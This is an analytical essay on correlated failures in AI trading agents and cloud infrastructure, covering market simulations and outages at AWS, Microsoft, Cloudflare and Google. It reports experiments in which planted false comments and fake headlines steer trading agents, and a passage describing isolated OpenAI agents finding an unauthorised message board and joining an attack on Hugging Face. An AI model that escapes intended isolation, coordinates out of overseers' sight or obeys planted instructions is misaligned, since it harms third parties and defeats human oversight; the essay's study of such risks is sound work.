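To measure this correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

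The remainders were more closely correlated in pairs of more capable models. A regression on capability and shared provider explained 47% of the variation in correlation between pairs when the researchers measured capability by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, and 58% when they used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a provider had no significant effect with either measure. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models would leave a variance of at least 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even a very large group of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

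Seven models is a small sample for such conclusions, and the 21 pairs aren't independent observations because each model appears in six of them. The evidence about providers is weaker still. The paper describes a panel of seven models but lists eight, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of sharing a provider, and Kim and colleagues found a small one when they compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Ross and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

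Correlation could also rise with capability for harmless reasons. The researchers removed only the response to the gap, so what remained would still be correlated between two models that both read an analyst's view correctly. Weaker models may answer less consistently, and this random variation lowers their measured correlation even after averaging five answers.

### Accurate information and false commentary

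In the simulated market, agents traded one stock for 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. Each market contained agents that all ran the same model, along with traders who bought and sold at random. The agents saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average order.

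Ross and colleagues tested three models, running each condition five times with different random seeds. The more random traders they replaced with agents, the more closely the price followed the true value. When agents made up the whole market, the remaining error was between about $1.33 and $2.10, and it was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the true value.

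The researchers then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the false version, all eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and instructed the agents to trade on a lower one. They ran each condition with three seeds.

With false comments, the error instead grew with the agents' share of the market, and it was five to seven times the baseline when there were only agents. Many of the agents' orders now pushed the price away from the true value, whereas every order they placed had pushed it towards that value when the comments were neutral.

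| Model | Shares per dollar of gap (λ) | Remaining error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction with false comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

For the false comments, the paper lists the Google model as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst in both results columns. That fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

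### What the agents had been told to do

The false comments specified which estimate to use, so agents that traded on the lower estimate were following an instruction and had little to judge. If the price had settled at that estimate, agents would have bought whenever it fell below and sold whenever it rose above. Because the true value was higher, only the purchases, about half of all orders, would have been in the right direction. The last column of the table is roughly consistent with that. The experiment therefore shows that someone who controls what every agent reads can move the price, but it doesn't show how easily ordinary false news would mislead the agents.

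The size of the error is harder to explain. Ross and colleagues say the baseline is a market of random traders. A price that stayed at $100 would be wrong by $10 on average over the 100 rounds, while a price 25–30% below the true value would be wrong by $26 to $31, only about three times as much. Either the agents pushed the price well past the lower estimate, or the five-to-sevenfold ratio refers to a different baseline, such as the same agents with neutral comments.

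The market also had no traders who knew the asset's true value and could profit by buying when the price fell below it. In a real market, such buyers would limit the fall. Each market used only one model, so these runs don't test whether mixing models would help or whether the correlation measured in the panel makes a market less stable. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that using a single asset simplifies the market and that they have not yet tested how the number of agents affects the result.

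The reassuring result has a similar weakness, because the researchers gave the agents an estimate of the true value, so their beating random traders is unsurprising. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested AI agents in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both make offers and must find the right price by bargaining. Markets of AI agents did not get as close to that price as markets of people did, and the models differed substantially from one another.

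### One fake headline, several models

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Wang and Saxena used newer models, ran most conditions 50 times, and included traders who bought whenever the price fell below the true value. They also presented the false information as a plain headline, with no instruction about how to trade.

Researchers first asked three models what to do with 300 shares of a company after an unsourced report that regulators were investigating its accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

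Wang and Saxena also tried four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, one of these, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

| Share of decisions to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, 2013 | almost never | 99% | 96% |
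| False report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Models from different makers don't always fall for the same story. Luna held its shares in 318 of its 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. A model can also seem to show good judgement when it is actually remembering the event. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and it often identified the 2013 hack. When Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time.

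Wang and Saxena then used the probabilities they had measured to simulate a market with hundreds of trading agents. Each agent held 300 shares of a stock worth $100 and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. They counted a price fall of at least 5% as a crash. The fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300.

The speed of the selling matters as much as its volume. Four hundred agents sold a total of 120,000 shares within about four minutes, and the price fell by 9.6% because the other traders couldn't buy fast enough. When a single seller sold the same number over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%.

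Agents can also amplify a price fall without a false report, because they all see the same price. In another test, a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2% for reasons unrelated to the agents. The price fell by 17.3% when the market included 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell as their losses grew. Luna's agents ignored price changes and had no effect on the fall. True news could also cause an overreaction. When the stock's actual value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value. This qualifies Ross and colleagues' finding that agents with accurate information stabilise a market. Their agents were told roughly what the share was worth, whereas Wang and Saxena's had to interpret the news and the price themselves.

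Wang and Saxena also tried making the agents less alike.

| Agents | Runs that crash after the fake headline, 200 agents | 400 agents | Fall after the large seller, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Headline reaches only half | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each on its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

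The first row differs slightly from the 92% above because it comes from a set of 30 runs. Mixing models hardly helped against the headline, since all three usually sold on it. It helped more against the large seller, because the models reacted differently to a falling price. Varying the timing protected the market best against the headline, but 600 agents on separate cycles still crashed the market 97% of the time.

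These results are for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, a crash required about 1,500 agents. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts run by AI agents in September 2026, so 1,500 would be about 1% of them. Those agents would all have to hold the same stock and use the same model. The agents in the experiment also had to decide from a short summary and could not look for a second source. A real agent that checked the news might behave more like Luna did with the Pentagon report.

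### Evidence from real markets

Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the 2013 Associated Press hoax erased $136 billion from markets in minutes, and they attribute the loss to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. Researchers don't yet have a comparable episode involving language models. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that there are no large-scale studies of the combined effect of many such agents on a market.

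One reason may be that professional investors still use AI cautiously. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said investors largely use AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that agents could make a crisis worse if they all respond alike. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the financial system hadn't yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, which quotes this judgement, argues that the greater danger comes from private individuals. Its author, a hydrologist who had never traded, used an AI coding agent to build a system that trades in prediction markets without supervision.

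The closest thing to large-scale evidence comes from fund holdings. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, compared the shares that large American investment managers list in their quarterly reports. They measured the cosine similarity between every pair of managers, which is 0 if two portfolios have no shares in common and 1 if they hold the same shares in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.089 from 2013 to late 2016 and 0.100 from then until 2022. It rose to 0.131 in mid-2020, during the Covid crisis.

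This shows that large portfolios became somewhat more alike, but not that AI was the reason. Meng and Chen chose late 2016 as the dividing line because investment firms began to use deep learning then, but other things changed in those years too. Similarity can even rise when nobody trades. Suppose two funds each have 30% of their money in the same company and the remaining 70% in one company that the other fund doesn't own. Their similarity is 0.16. If the shared company's stock price doubles and the other prices stay the same, it rises to 0.42.

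Meng and Chen tried to isolate the effect of AI with an instrumental variable, a factor that should influence similarity between funds only by making a fund more likely to adopt AI. They measured the proportion of each fund's money in the 50 most widely held companies before 2016, which they treated as a sign of openness to technology. They multiplied this by how similar the other funds had become and found that the result predicted convergence.

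A fund with most of its money in popular companies already resembles other funds, and could come to resemble them more without adopting any AI. To account for this, Meng and Chen controlled for index investing and holdings of very large companies. Their measure also did not predict convergence before 2016, which is reassuring. They call the result "suggestive causal evidence", which seems fair.

Even if AI did cause the change, the study provides little evidence about language-model agents, because its comparison of portfolios stops at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Quarterly holdings also cannot show whether funds sell in the same minute. Meng and Chen had no access to detailed trading records, so they used their own model to generate the paper's figures for price falls and correlations within a single day. Their estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger also comes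 from that model.

A second paper by Meng and Chen, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), reports that similarity rose by 58% among pairs of funds that use AI and by 19% among other pairs. That would be much stronger evidence, but the paper also describes simulated portfolios built to match the statistics of real ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from actual funds. The Straits Times article *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* presented the greater convergence among heavy users of AI as a finding about real portfolios.

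The same article describes a more direct test of shared vulnerability, though it used historical prices rather than live trading. Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov of the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading systems around language models. All ten made money over 14 months, but all made worse decisions after the researchers altered headlines in ways a human reader would barely notice. In the worst case, an alteration affecting one stock on one day reduced a system's total return by about 18 percentage points.

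### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to work in isolation found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. About 700 of them eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that research organisation and a Redwood Research contractor, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on the board.

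A risk estimate that assumed the agents were isolated would have been badly wrong. If each agent had a 1% chance of joining an attack, independent of the others, about 12 of the 1,200 would have joined, and almost never more than 30. Once the agents could communicate, one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others.

We can't tell from the number of agents that joined how much the board contributed. All the agents came from one developer, so their shared training might have been a common cause, inclining many of them to attack even without exchanging messages. If the messages persuaded them, the decision spread as a cascade. METR's description of a coordinated attack suggests that the board mattered, but about 500 agents didn't join, so contact with the others wasn't always enough.

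In Nagaraj and Lee's model of AI fleets, a compromised agent can affect others through persuasion as well as through technical connections. If persuasion alone can sustain an outbreak, dividing the technical network into separate parts no longer contains it.

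## Could one failure reach several societies at once?

When Baidu's robotaxis blocked roads in Wuhan, the rest of China could carry on and send help if the city needed it. The worst fear about correlated failure is that a common fault could disable or misdirect essential services in many countries at once, leaving none with spare capacity to help the others.

For an outage to become a catastrophe of this kind, five conditions have to hold:

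1. Systems in many countries depend on whatever has failed.
2. They fail at about the same time, before any of them has recovered.
3. They perform essential functions, such as supplying food and fuel, moving money or treating patients.
4. No fallback works well enough, so people can't do the work in some other way.
5. Recovery takes longer than stocks of food, fuel, cash or medicine last.

The first two conditions matter because countries can usually lend each other capacity. Suppose ten countries of equal size each have 10% more hospital capacity than they need, and a fault halves the capacity of every country it hits, leaving each able to treat only 55% of its patients. If the fault hits one country, the other nine together have twice the spare capacity needed to cover its shortfall. If it hits five, the other five can cover only 22% of the combined shortfall.

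The last two conditions depend on each other. If a hospital has enough medicine for *S* days, and its staff can still arrange a share *m* of normal deliveries by telephone, the medicine lasts *S*/(1 − *m*) days. With four days' stock, it lasts ten days if the staff can arrange 60% of deliveries, but only five if they can arrange 20%. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

### The AWS outage of October 2025

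Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its region in Northern Virginia began to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the trouble to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB's address through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses by name. For more than two and a half hours, DynamoDB's main DNS record for the region was empty.

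AWS keeps these entries up to date with two kinds of program. A Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, in separate locations, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one fails. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote this with its old one. The second Enactor then ran its usual clean-up, which deleted the old plan and with it every address in the entry. After that, no Enactor could apply a new plan, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. This failure could happen only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which it did for reliability.

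The engineers restored the entry by 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted almost twelve more hours because the fault had caused further failures. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost its record of which ones it controlled. It tried to register them all again, but there were so many that attempts timed out and returned to the queue, and it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they began restricting incoming work and restarting machines at 4:14 a.m., and the system recovered by 5:28 a.m. New servers then started without working network connections, which led automatic health checks to take good equipment out of service.

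Nearly everything was working again by 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after the outage began, though AWS didn't finish restoring some data-analysis clusters until the next morning. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* puts the outage at 15 hours and 32 minutes, about an hour longer than AWS's times imply. It also reports that Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received over 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations, with the largest numbers from the United States, Britain and Germany. Briefly's *AWS Disruption Exposes Fragility in Critical Cloud Infrastructure* reports that the outage affected more than 60 countries, but AWS doesn't give a figure.

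In Britain, the outage disrupted Lloyds Banking Group and the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, according to Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*. Doug Madory of the monitoring company Kentik told Fortune (2025) that many AWS customers use the Virginia region wherever they are. Even customers who had chosen another region could depend on Virginia in hidden ways. For example, AWS's Redshift service checked one type of login there, so users everywhere with that type couldn't log in for about an hour and a half.

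### A wider failure at Microsoft

The Microsoft outage that began on 12 November 2026 showed more clearly how a failure can spread between countries. It started in the gateway servers that connect users to email and other Microsoft 365 services. According to Rediff's *Microsoft Massive Outage* (2026), a July update introduced a defect that did no harm for more than three months. The defect took effect when extra traffic from Microsoft Teams reached the gateway at the busiest time of the American day, while nearly 14% of the servers were out of service.

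As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's software automatically sent their users to the ones that still worked. If a share *f* of the servers has failed, each remaining server must handle 1/(1 − *f*) times its normal load, or twice as much when half have failed and five times as much when 80% have. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Safeguards that should have confined the failure to one part of the network didn't work. Downdetector figures in Enikos' *Microsoft* (2026) show reports jumping tenfold in Britain, India and New Zealand within 12 minutes of each other, and the problem reaching 74 countries and territories in about an hour.

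The update had taken several weeks to reach all of Microsoft's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. So even a change that spreads slowly can make systems fail together if its fault stays hidden until they all have the change.

Much of the affected work continued in other ways. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for two days because lawyers couldn't reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. England's NHS Supply Chain, which delivers medical supplies, kept its warehouses and transport running, and its staff could phone customers. In Hamilton, New Zealand, residents could still pay bills at the council's counter. But New Zealand's immigration service stopped processing visa applications, according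 to UNIAN's *Глобальний збій Microsoft порушив роботу офісів, шкіл і держслужб по всьому світу*. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) says no email was lost.

| Condition | AWS, October 2025 | Microsoft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many countries | Met | Met |
| Same time | Met | Met |
| Essential functions | Partly met (banks, tax authority) | Partly met (courts, police email, medical orders) |
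| No working fallback | Mostly not met (running servers and copies of data in other regions still worked) | Mostly not met (telephones, counters, later deadlines) |
| Recovery slower than stocks last | Not met (about 14.5 hours) | Not met (about 24 hours) |

Neither outage came close to meeting the fifth condition, since a pharmacy with two days' stock could have outlasted both. The table's entry for the fourth condition is less certain than it looks, because a fallback can depend on the service it is supposed to replace. During the AWS outage, callers to companies that use Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence. A hospital that planned to take orders by telephone through Amazon Connect if its website failed would have lost its website and its telephones at the same time.

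### What is documented and what is forecast

Good evidence shows that many countries depend on a few cloud companies. AWS has 38% of the market for cloud infrastructure, according to figures from the research firm Gartner that CBS News cited after the AWS outage. More than 430 million people use Microsoft 365, according to the company's website, and over 90% of the Fortune 500 use its AI assistant, Copilot. But these figures don't show how many essential services would stop without AWS or Microsoft. A food company, for example, counts as a Copilot user even if only its marketing department has it.

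The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries, more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A failure of the leading models would therefore affect some societies far more than others. It's unclear how much the less affected countries could help, since many have little spare capacity.

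A fault at one company can also disrupt the AI services that connect to it. During the Microsoft outage, the tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models read a customer's Microsoft email and calendar stopped working properly. An AI agent that handles a ministry's correspondence would have lost access to it even though the model was running normally.

The catastrophic claim also depends on a forecast that AI systems will run essential services in many countries and that people will no longer be able to run them without AI. Companies are beginning to move in this direction. Five days after the outage started, Microsoft announced the first release of Copilot Autopilot, an agent with its own identity and memory that follows up on recurring work. But it prompts people to review important actions, and Microsoft is offering it only to customers in its Frontier program for now.

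### When governments share a wrong judgement

In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) imagines a diplomatic crisis in which several governments use similarly trained AI models. The models all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war and recommend aggressive countermeasures. Officials are used to the models being right, so they follow the advice, and each government's response provokes the others. The scenario, which prue calls "somewhat absurd and imperfect", isn't evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates why a shared wrong judgement could last longer than an outage.

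AWS's engineers found the source of their failure in 50 minutes because programs had stopped working. A wrong assessment of military drills would give no such obvious sign, and asking an ally with a similar system would only seem to confirm it, as with the two banks' fraud screens. Gradient Institute (2026) likewise argues that agreement among AI agents built on one model is weak evidence that they are right.

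Suppose three governments each ask an AI system whether a neighbouring country is preparing to attack. Before asking, they put the chance at 1%. Each system recognises 90% of real preparations but raises a false alarm over 10% of harmless drills. If the systems' errors are independent and all three raise the alarm, the chance of an attack rises to 88%. If the systems always give the same answer, the second and third alarms add no information, and the chance rises to only about 8%. Governments that mistook identical systems for independent ones would believe that war was very likely when it was unlikely. Real systems from different makers would fall between these cases, since their errors are similar but not identical.

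Backup systems can also fail to detect incorrect information. During the outage, AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass a component that handled account information if that component stopped responding. But the component responded with invalid information instead, so the site blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours.

The effects of a mistaken judgement may be hard to undo even after someone discovers it. AWS could restore the missing addresses, but a government can't as easily reverse a mobilisation once its neighbours have responded. Eurasia Review gives a more ordinary example. A hospital's AI agent orders supplies just before losing its connection. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent may order everything again when it reconnects. Someone has to check whether the first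 order went through before letting the agent continue. If this happened at thousands of hospitals at once, suppliers could spend days sorting out duplicate orders.

### The people needed for recovery

During the Microsoft outage, NHS Supply Chain could fall back on the telephone because its staff knew how to handle orders without the usual forms. If AI agents placed nearly all the orders for a decade, fewer people would know whom to call or what a normal order looks like. In the example of the hospital with four days of medicine, the supply lasts ten days if staff can arrange 60% of deliveries, but only five if they can arrange 20%. With that loss of skill, the hospital would run out of medicine during a week-long outage.

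Repairing the shared service also takes specialist knowledge. The Register claimed, according to the technology newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that AWS's recovery took so long partly because experienced staff had left. AWS's account doesn't mention departures, but it does show that its engineers needed nearly two hours to find an effective remedy for the server-management system. If a failure hit many countries, they would all need the same few experts.

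### Reasons to doubt the catastrophe

Widespread outages have so far been short, which supports the sceptics. The disruptions at AWS and Microsoft each lasted about a day or less. CrowdStrike's took days to clear, not months.

Physical damage can cause longer disruptions, but it is usually local. In March 2026, drone strikes hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and further drone activity disrupted them again weeks later (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). AWS's customers moved their work to other Amazon data centres. A software fault can reach every country within an hour, but engineers can usually reverse it much faster than they could rebuild a data centre. A catastrophe would require a failure that spreads as widely as a software fault and takes as long to repair as physical damage. A war that damaged data centres on several continents might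 cause such a failure, as might malicious software that destroyed backups.

A short record can't rule this out. Even if the next ten major outages all ended within a week, that would be weak evidence that long ones are rare. If 26% of major outages lasted longer than a week, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing ten short ones in a row.

Shared judgements are also less uniform than prue's scenario implies. Two governments that use the same model will give it different instructions and different secret information, and their officials can check its advice against satellite images or reports from diplomats. But different instructions may help only up to a point. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, giving the agents different personalities prevented most crashes after the fake headline, but only when there were few enough agents.

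### Would national AI systems help?

After the AWS outage, Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, asked why so many critical British institutions relied on a data centre on the American east coast. Computing's *AWS outage exposes critical cloud vulnerabilities and raises sovereignty concerns* quotes him and reports that some members of Parliament share his concern. Boost has a commercial interest in the answer, since Civo sells an alternative, but a national system would protect against some failures.

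One of these is a loss of access without a technical fault. Bain's *Resilience by Design* (2026) warns companies that government policy and export controls can restrict their access to AI models. A single decision could cut off several countries on the same day, and their engineers could not restore the service. The cut-off could easily last longer than any outage so far, which makes it one of the more plausible ways to meet the fifth condition.

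However, locating a system at home exposes it to domestic faults. In October 2026, a faulty underground cable cut the power to a Google data centre in London, and services that British banks, courts and hospitals use had problems for about six hours. In 2022, a data-centre fire in South Korea disrupted the services of Kakao, a technology company. The consultant Rayad Kamal Ayub says in Khaleej Times' *Asia’s AI ambitions face growing risks* (2026) that the loss of power disabled Kakao's monitoring tools, and that much of the information needed to restore its services was stored at the failed site.

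A national system also has to differ from the foreign one in whatever part fails. A country that downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own servers can keep using it if the developer's cloud fails, but the model will still have any flaws it came with. A country that trains its own model may use much of the same data, or even the output of foreign models, and so may share their flaws. The table compares these options with buying an AI service from abroad.

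| Cause of failure | Foreign AI service | Foreign model on domestic servers | Model trained at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign supplier's cloud fails | Exposed | Protected | Protected |
| Foreign government cuts off access | Exposed | Keeps running, but without updates | Protected, apart from imported chips |
| Foreign model has a flaw | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if it learned the same flaw |
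| International data feed contains an error | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Domestic data centre loses power | Mostly protected | Exposed | Exposed |

All three options may also rely on the same hardware. Most advanced AI runs on Nvidia chips, and prue notes that one flaw in the software that controls them could affect many governments' systems at once.

How much copying matters depends on how reliable the national systems are. Suppose ten countries share a foreign service that fails one day a year, and they replace it with ten national systems that each fail five days a year because each has a smaller team. If the failures are independent, all ten systems will almost never fail on the same day. But if a fifth of each system's failures come from a model they all copied, all ten will still fail together one day a year. The countries would have spent a great deal of money, and each would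 have four more days of failure a year, without making joint failures any rarer.

National systems could also cut countries off from help. When drones hit the Gulf data centres, AWS's customers needed somewhere else to run their programs. A law requiring them to keep all their data in their own country would have left them without an alternative. Countries that stopped sharing data would also lose early warnings, such as reports of a new cyberattack or disease that appeared elsewhere first.

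A country could avoid most of these costs by using the shared service and keeping a national system in reserve. If the two systems failed independently at the same rates, both would be down on the same day only about once in 73 years. But the reserve must be ready to take over at short notice, and Ayub warns that a second provider offers little protection if it shares the first one's network or recovery tools.

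## Which engineering limits keep a shared failure small, and what do they cost?

A national reserve limits the damage after a shared service fails, but the company that runs the service can also limit how many customers a fault reaches. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after the company's second large outage in three weeks, put this work ahead of everything else. On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the programme, which it calls "Code Orange: Fail Small", though one of the changes had caused a new outage in February.

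### Sending a file to a few machines first

In a *staged release*, a company sends a change to a small share of its machines, then to more only if the first ones keep working normally. If they don't, software automatically restores the previous version.

Suppose a company updates a feed every five minutes and sends it to 100,000 machines. That makes 288 files a day, or about 105,000 a year. If one file in 100,000 is bad, the company sends out a bad one about once a year. Sending that file to every machine at once would crash all 100,000. If the company first sends each file to 1% of the machines and waits five minutes before sending it to the rest, the bad file crashes 1,000.

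The price is that the other 99,000 machines are always five minutes further behind an attacker. To compare the two harms, say that a crash takes three hours to repair. Staging then avoids 297,000 machine-hours of outage a year (99,000 × 3). But each new attack finds 99,000 machines exposed for an extra five minutes, which is 8,250 machine-hours. If an hour of exposure does a hundredth as much harm on average as an hour of outage, staging is worthwhile unless there are more than about 3,600 new attacks a year, or ten a day. (Apart from the arithmetic, these figures are invented.)

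Delaying security patches becomes riskier as attackers get faster. Google's threat intelligence team reported in November 2026 that an AI framework could turn patches into working attacks without human help, according to João (2026) in *The Internet Brief #2*. He also attributes some of that month's outages to companies patching in a hurry.

Before Code Orange, Cloudflare released its software in stages but sent configuration, including the file that caused the November 2025 outage, to its whole network within seconds. It has since built Snapstone, a tool that bundles a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it if the network's health gets worse. Cloudflare (2026) claims that if the November file went out now, the system would catch it before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. The company says that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the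 network instantly, so some presumably still do.

CrowdStrike made a similar change after July 2024. Its *Executive Summary* (2024) says that new detection rules now pass through successive groups of machines before general release, and that customers have more control over when they receive them. Customer control should stop everyone from installing a bad file at once, but some customers will also be slow to install a good one. João and his colleagues at the data company IPinfo tracked who installed an emergency fix for PHP, a programming language used by many websites, after its release on 21 October 2026. Two weeks later, 96% of sites showed a fixed version at hosting companies that update their customers' sites for them, compared with 23% on cloud servers that owners update themselves.

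### What a short trial misses

A five-minute trial works well for catching a bad file that crashes every machine that loads it, but poorly for one that crashes machines only under an unusual combination of circumstances, as the same example with 1,000 test machines shows.

| Chance that a machine with the bad file crashes within five minutes | Chance of at least one crash in the trial | Crashes every five minutes once all 100,000 machines have the file |
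|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 |

In the last row, the company would need about 30 such trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash. It could get that chance by testing the file on 30% of its machines, which would put far more of them at risk, or on 1,000 machines for two and a half hours, by which time the feed would have produced 30 newer files. Even then, engineers might ignore a single crash because computers crash for other reasons.

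Google had a failure of this kind in June 2025. According to its report, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had released new code region by region to check customers' quotas. The release revealed no problem because the faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said it would have caught the fault with a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few projects at a time. Google had installed the code gradually, but without a flag the code could start running everywhere at once.

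Other faults appear only after a change has passed its health checks. Microsoft's Azure Front Door does a similar job to Cloudflare's network. On 29 October 2025 a faulty configuration change caused a global disruption that lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025). Microsoft had released the change in stages, and it had passed every health check. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that each server reported success as soon as it had loaded the change. The crash came later, when a background process cleaned up the old data.

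Microsoft now makes servers finish this work before they report success, and it has added stages and longer waits between them. A customer's change used to reach the whole network in 5 to 10 minutes, but after the repairs it took about 45. By March 2026 Microsoft had cut this to about 20 minutes, partly by adding a process called the Food Taster to every server (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Azure Front Door*). This process loads each change before the rest of the server does and handles no customer traffic. When engineers deliberately gave it a faulty file in a January drill, the Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing.

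None of these health checks would detect an AI system that runs smoothly but makes bad decisions, so the company has to monitor the decisions too. A staged release can catch a fraud feed that wrongly blocks a supermarket chain, because refused payments at its tills jump within minutes. It does little against a feed that wrongly clears stolen cards, because the fraud may not surface until cardholders read their statements, and a bank can't hold back every update for a month.

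### Keeping the last good data

A machine can keep using its old file when a new one fails a check. Cloudflare's software crashed because the November file contained too many items. It would now reject that file and keep using the previous version. If there were no previous version, it would let visitors through without the bot filter, which Cloudflare calls "failing open". For some of its other products, Cloudflare prefers to "fail closed" and block the traffic.

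A bank has to make the same choice for its fraud screen. If it loses the feed and has no saved copy, it can approve payments using only its own records and lose more money to thieves, or refuse them and leave honest customers unable to pay. The better choice may differ for a £10 lunch and a £10,000 transfer.

Data also becomes less reliable with age, at a rate that depends on what it describes. A day-old list of features for recognising bots is probably almost as good as a new one. A day-old list of stolen cards misses cards stolen today, and a day-old list of authorised staff may admit someone the company dismissed this morning.

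The method works only if the saved copy is good. Azure Front Door stored the result of each completed release as its "last known good" configuration. Because the bad change of 29 October had passed every check, it replaced the good copy. Tiwari and colleagues report that engineers can now return to any earlier version with one click. Microsoft also runs some of its own critical services on a separate fleet with day-old configuration, so a slow fault has a day to appear elsewhere first.

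Saved data is most valuable when a machine restarts. In October 2025, a defect made Azure's servers discard their saved copies of customer settings after crashing, and rebuilding the settings for hundreds of thousands of customers took about four and a half hours. The servers now keep these copies and discard only the settings of customers that fail a check. They will also load the busiest customers' settings first, which Microsoft expected to cut recovery from a worst-case crash to under ten minutes.

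Amazon Web Services uses the term "static stability" for a system that keeps doing what it was already doing when its updates stop. *Static stability using Availability Zones* gives the example of a server that stores all the routes its network traffic needs. If the central system fails, the server won't receive updates about new machines, but its existing connections keep working. Some of Microsoft's network gateways lacked this protection on 30 September 2026. *Azure status history* (2026) reports that some recently upgraded gateways couldn't retrieve the configuration they needed from a central service.

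### The outage of 20 February 2026

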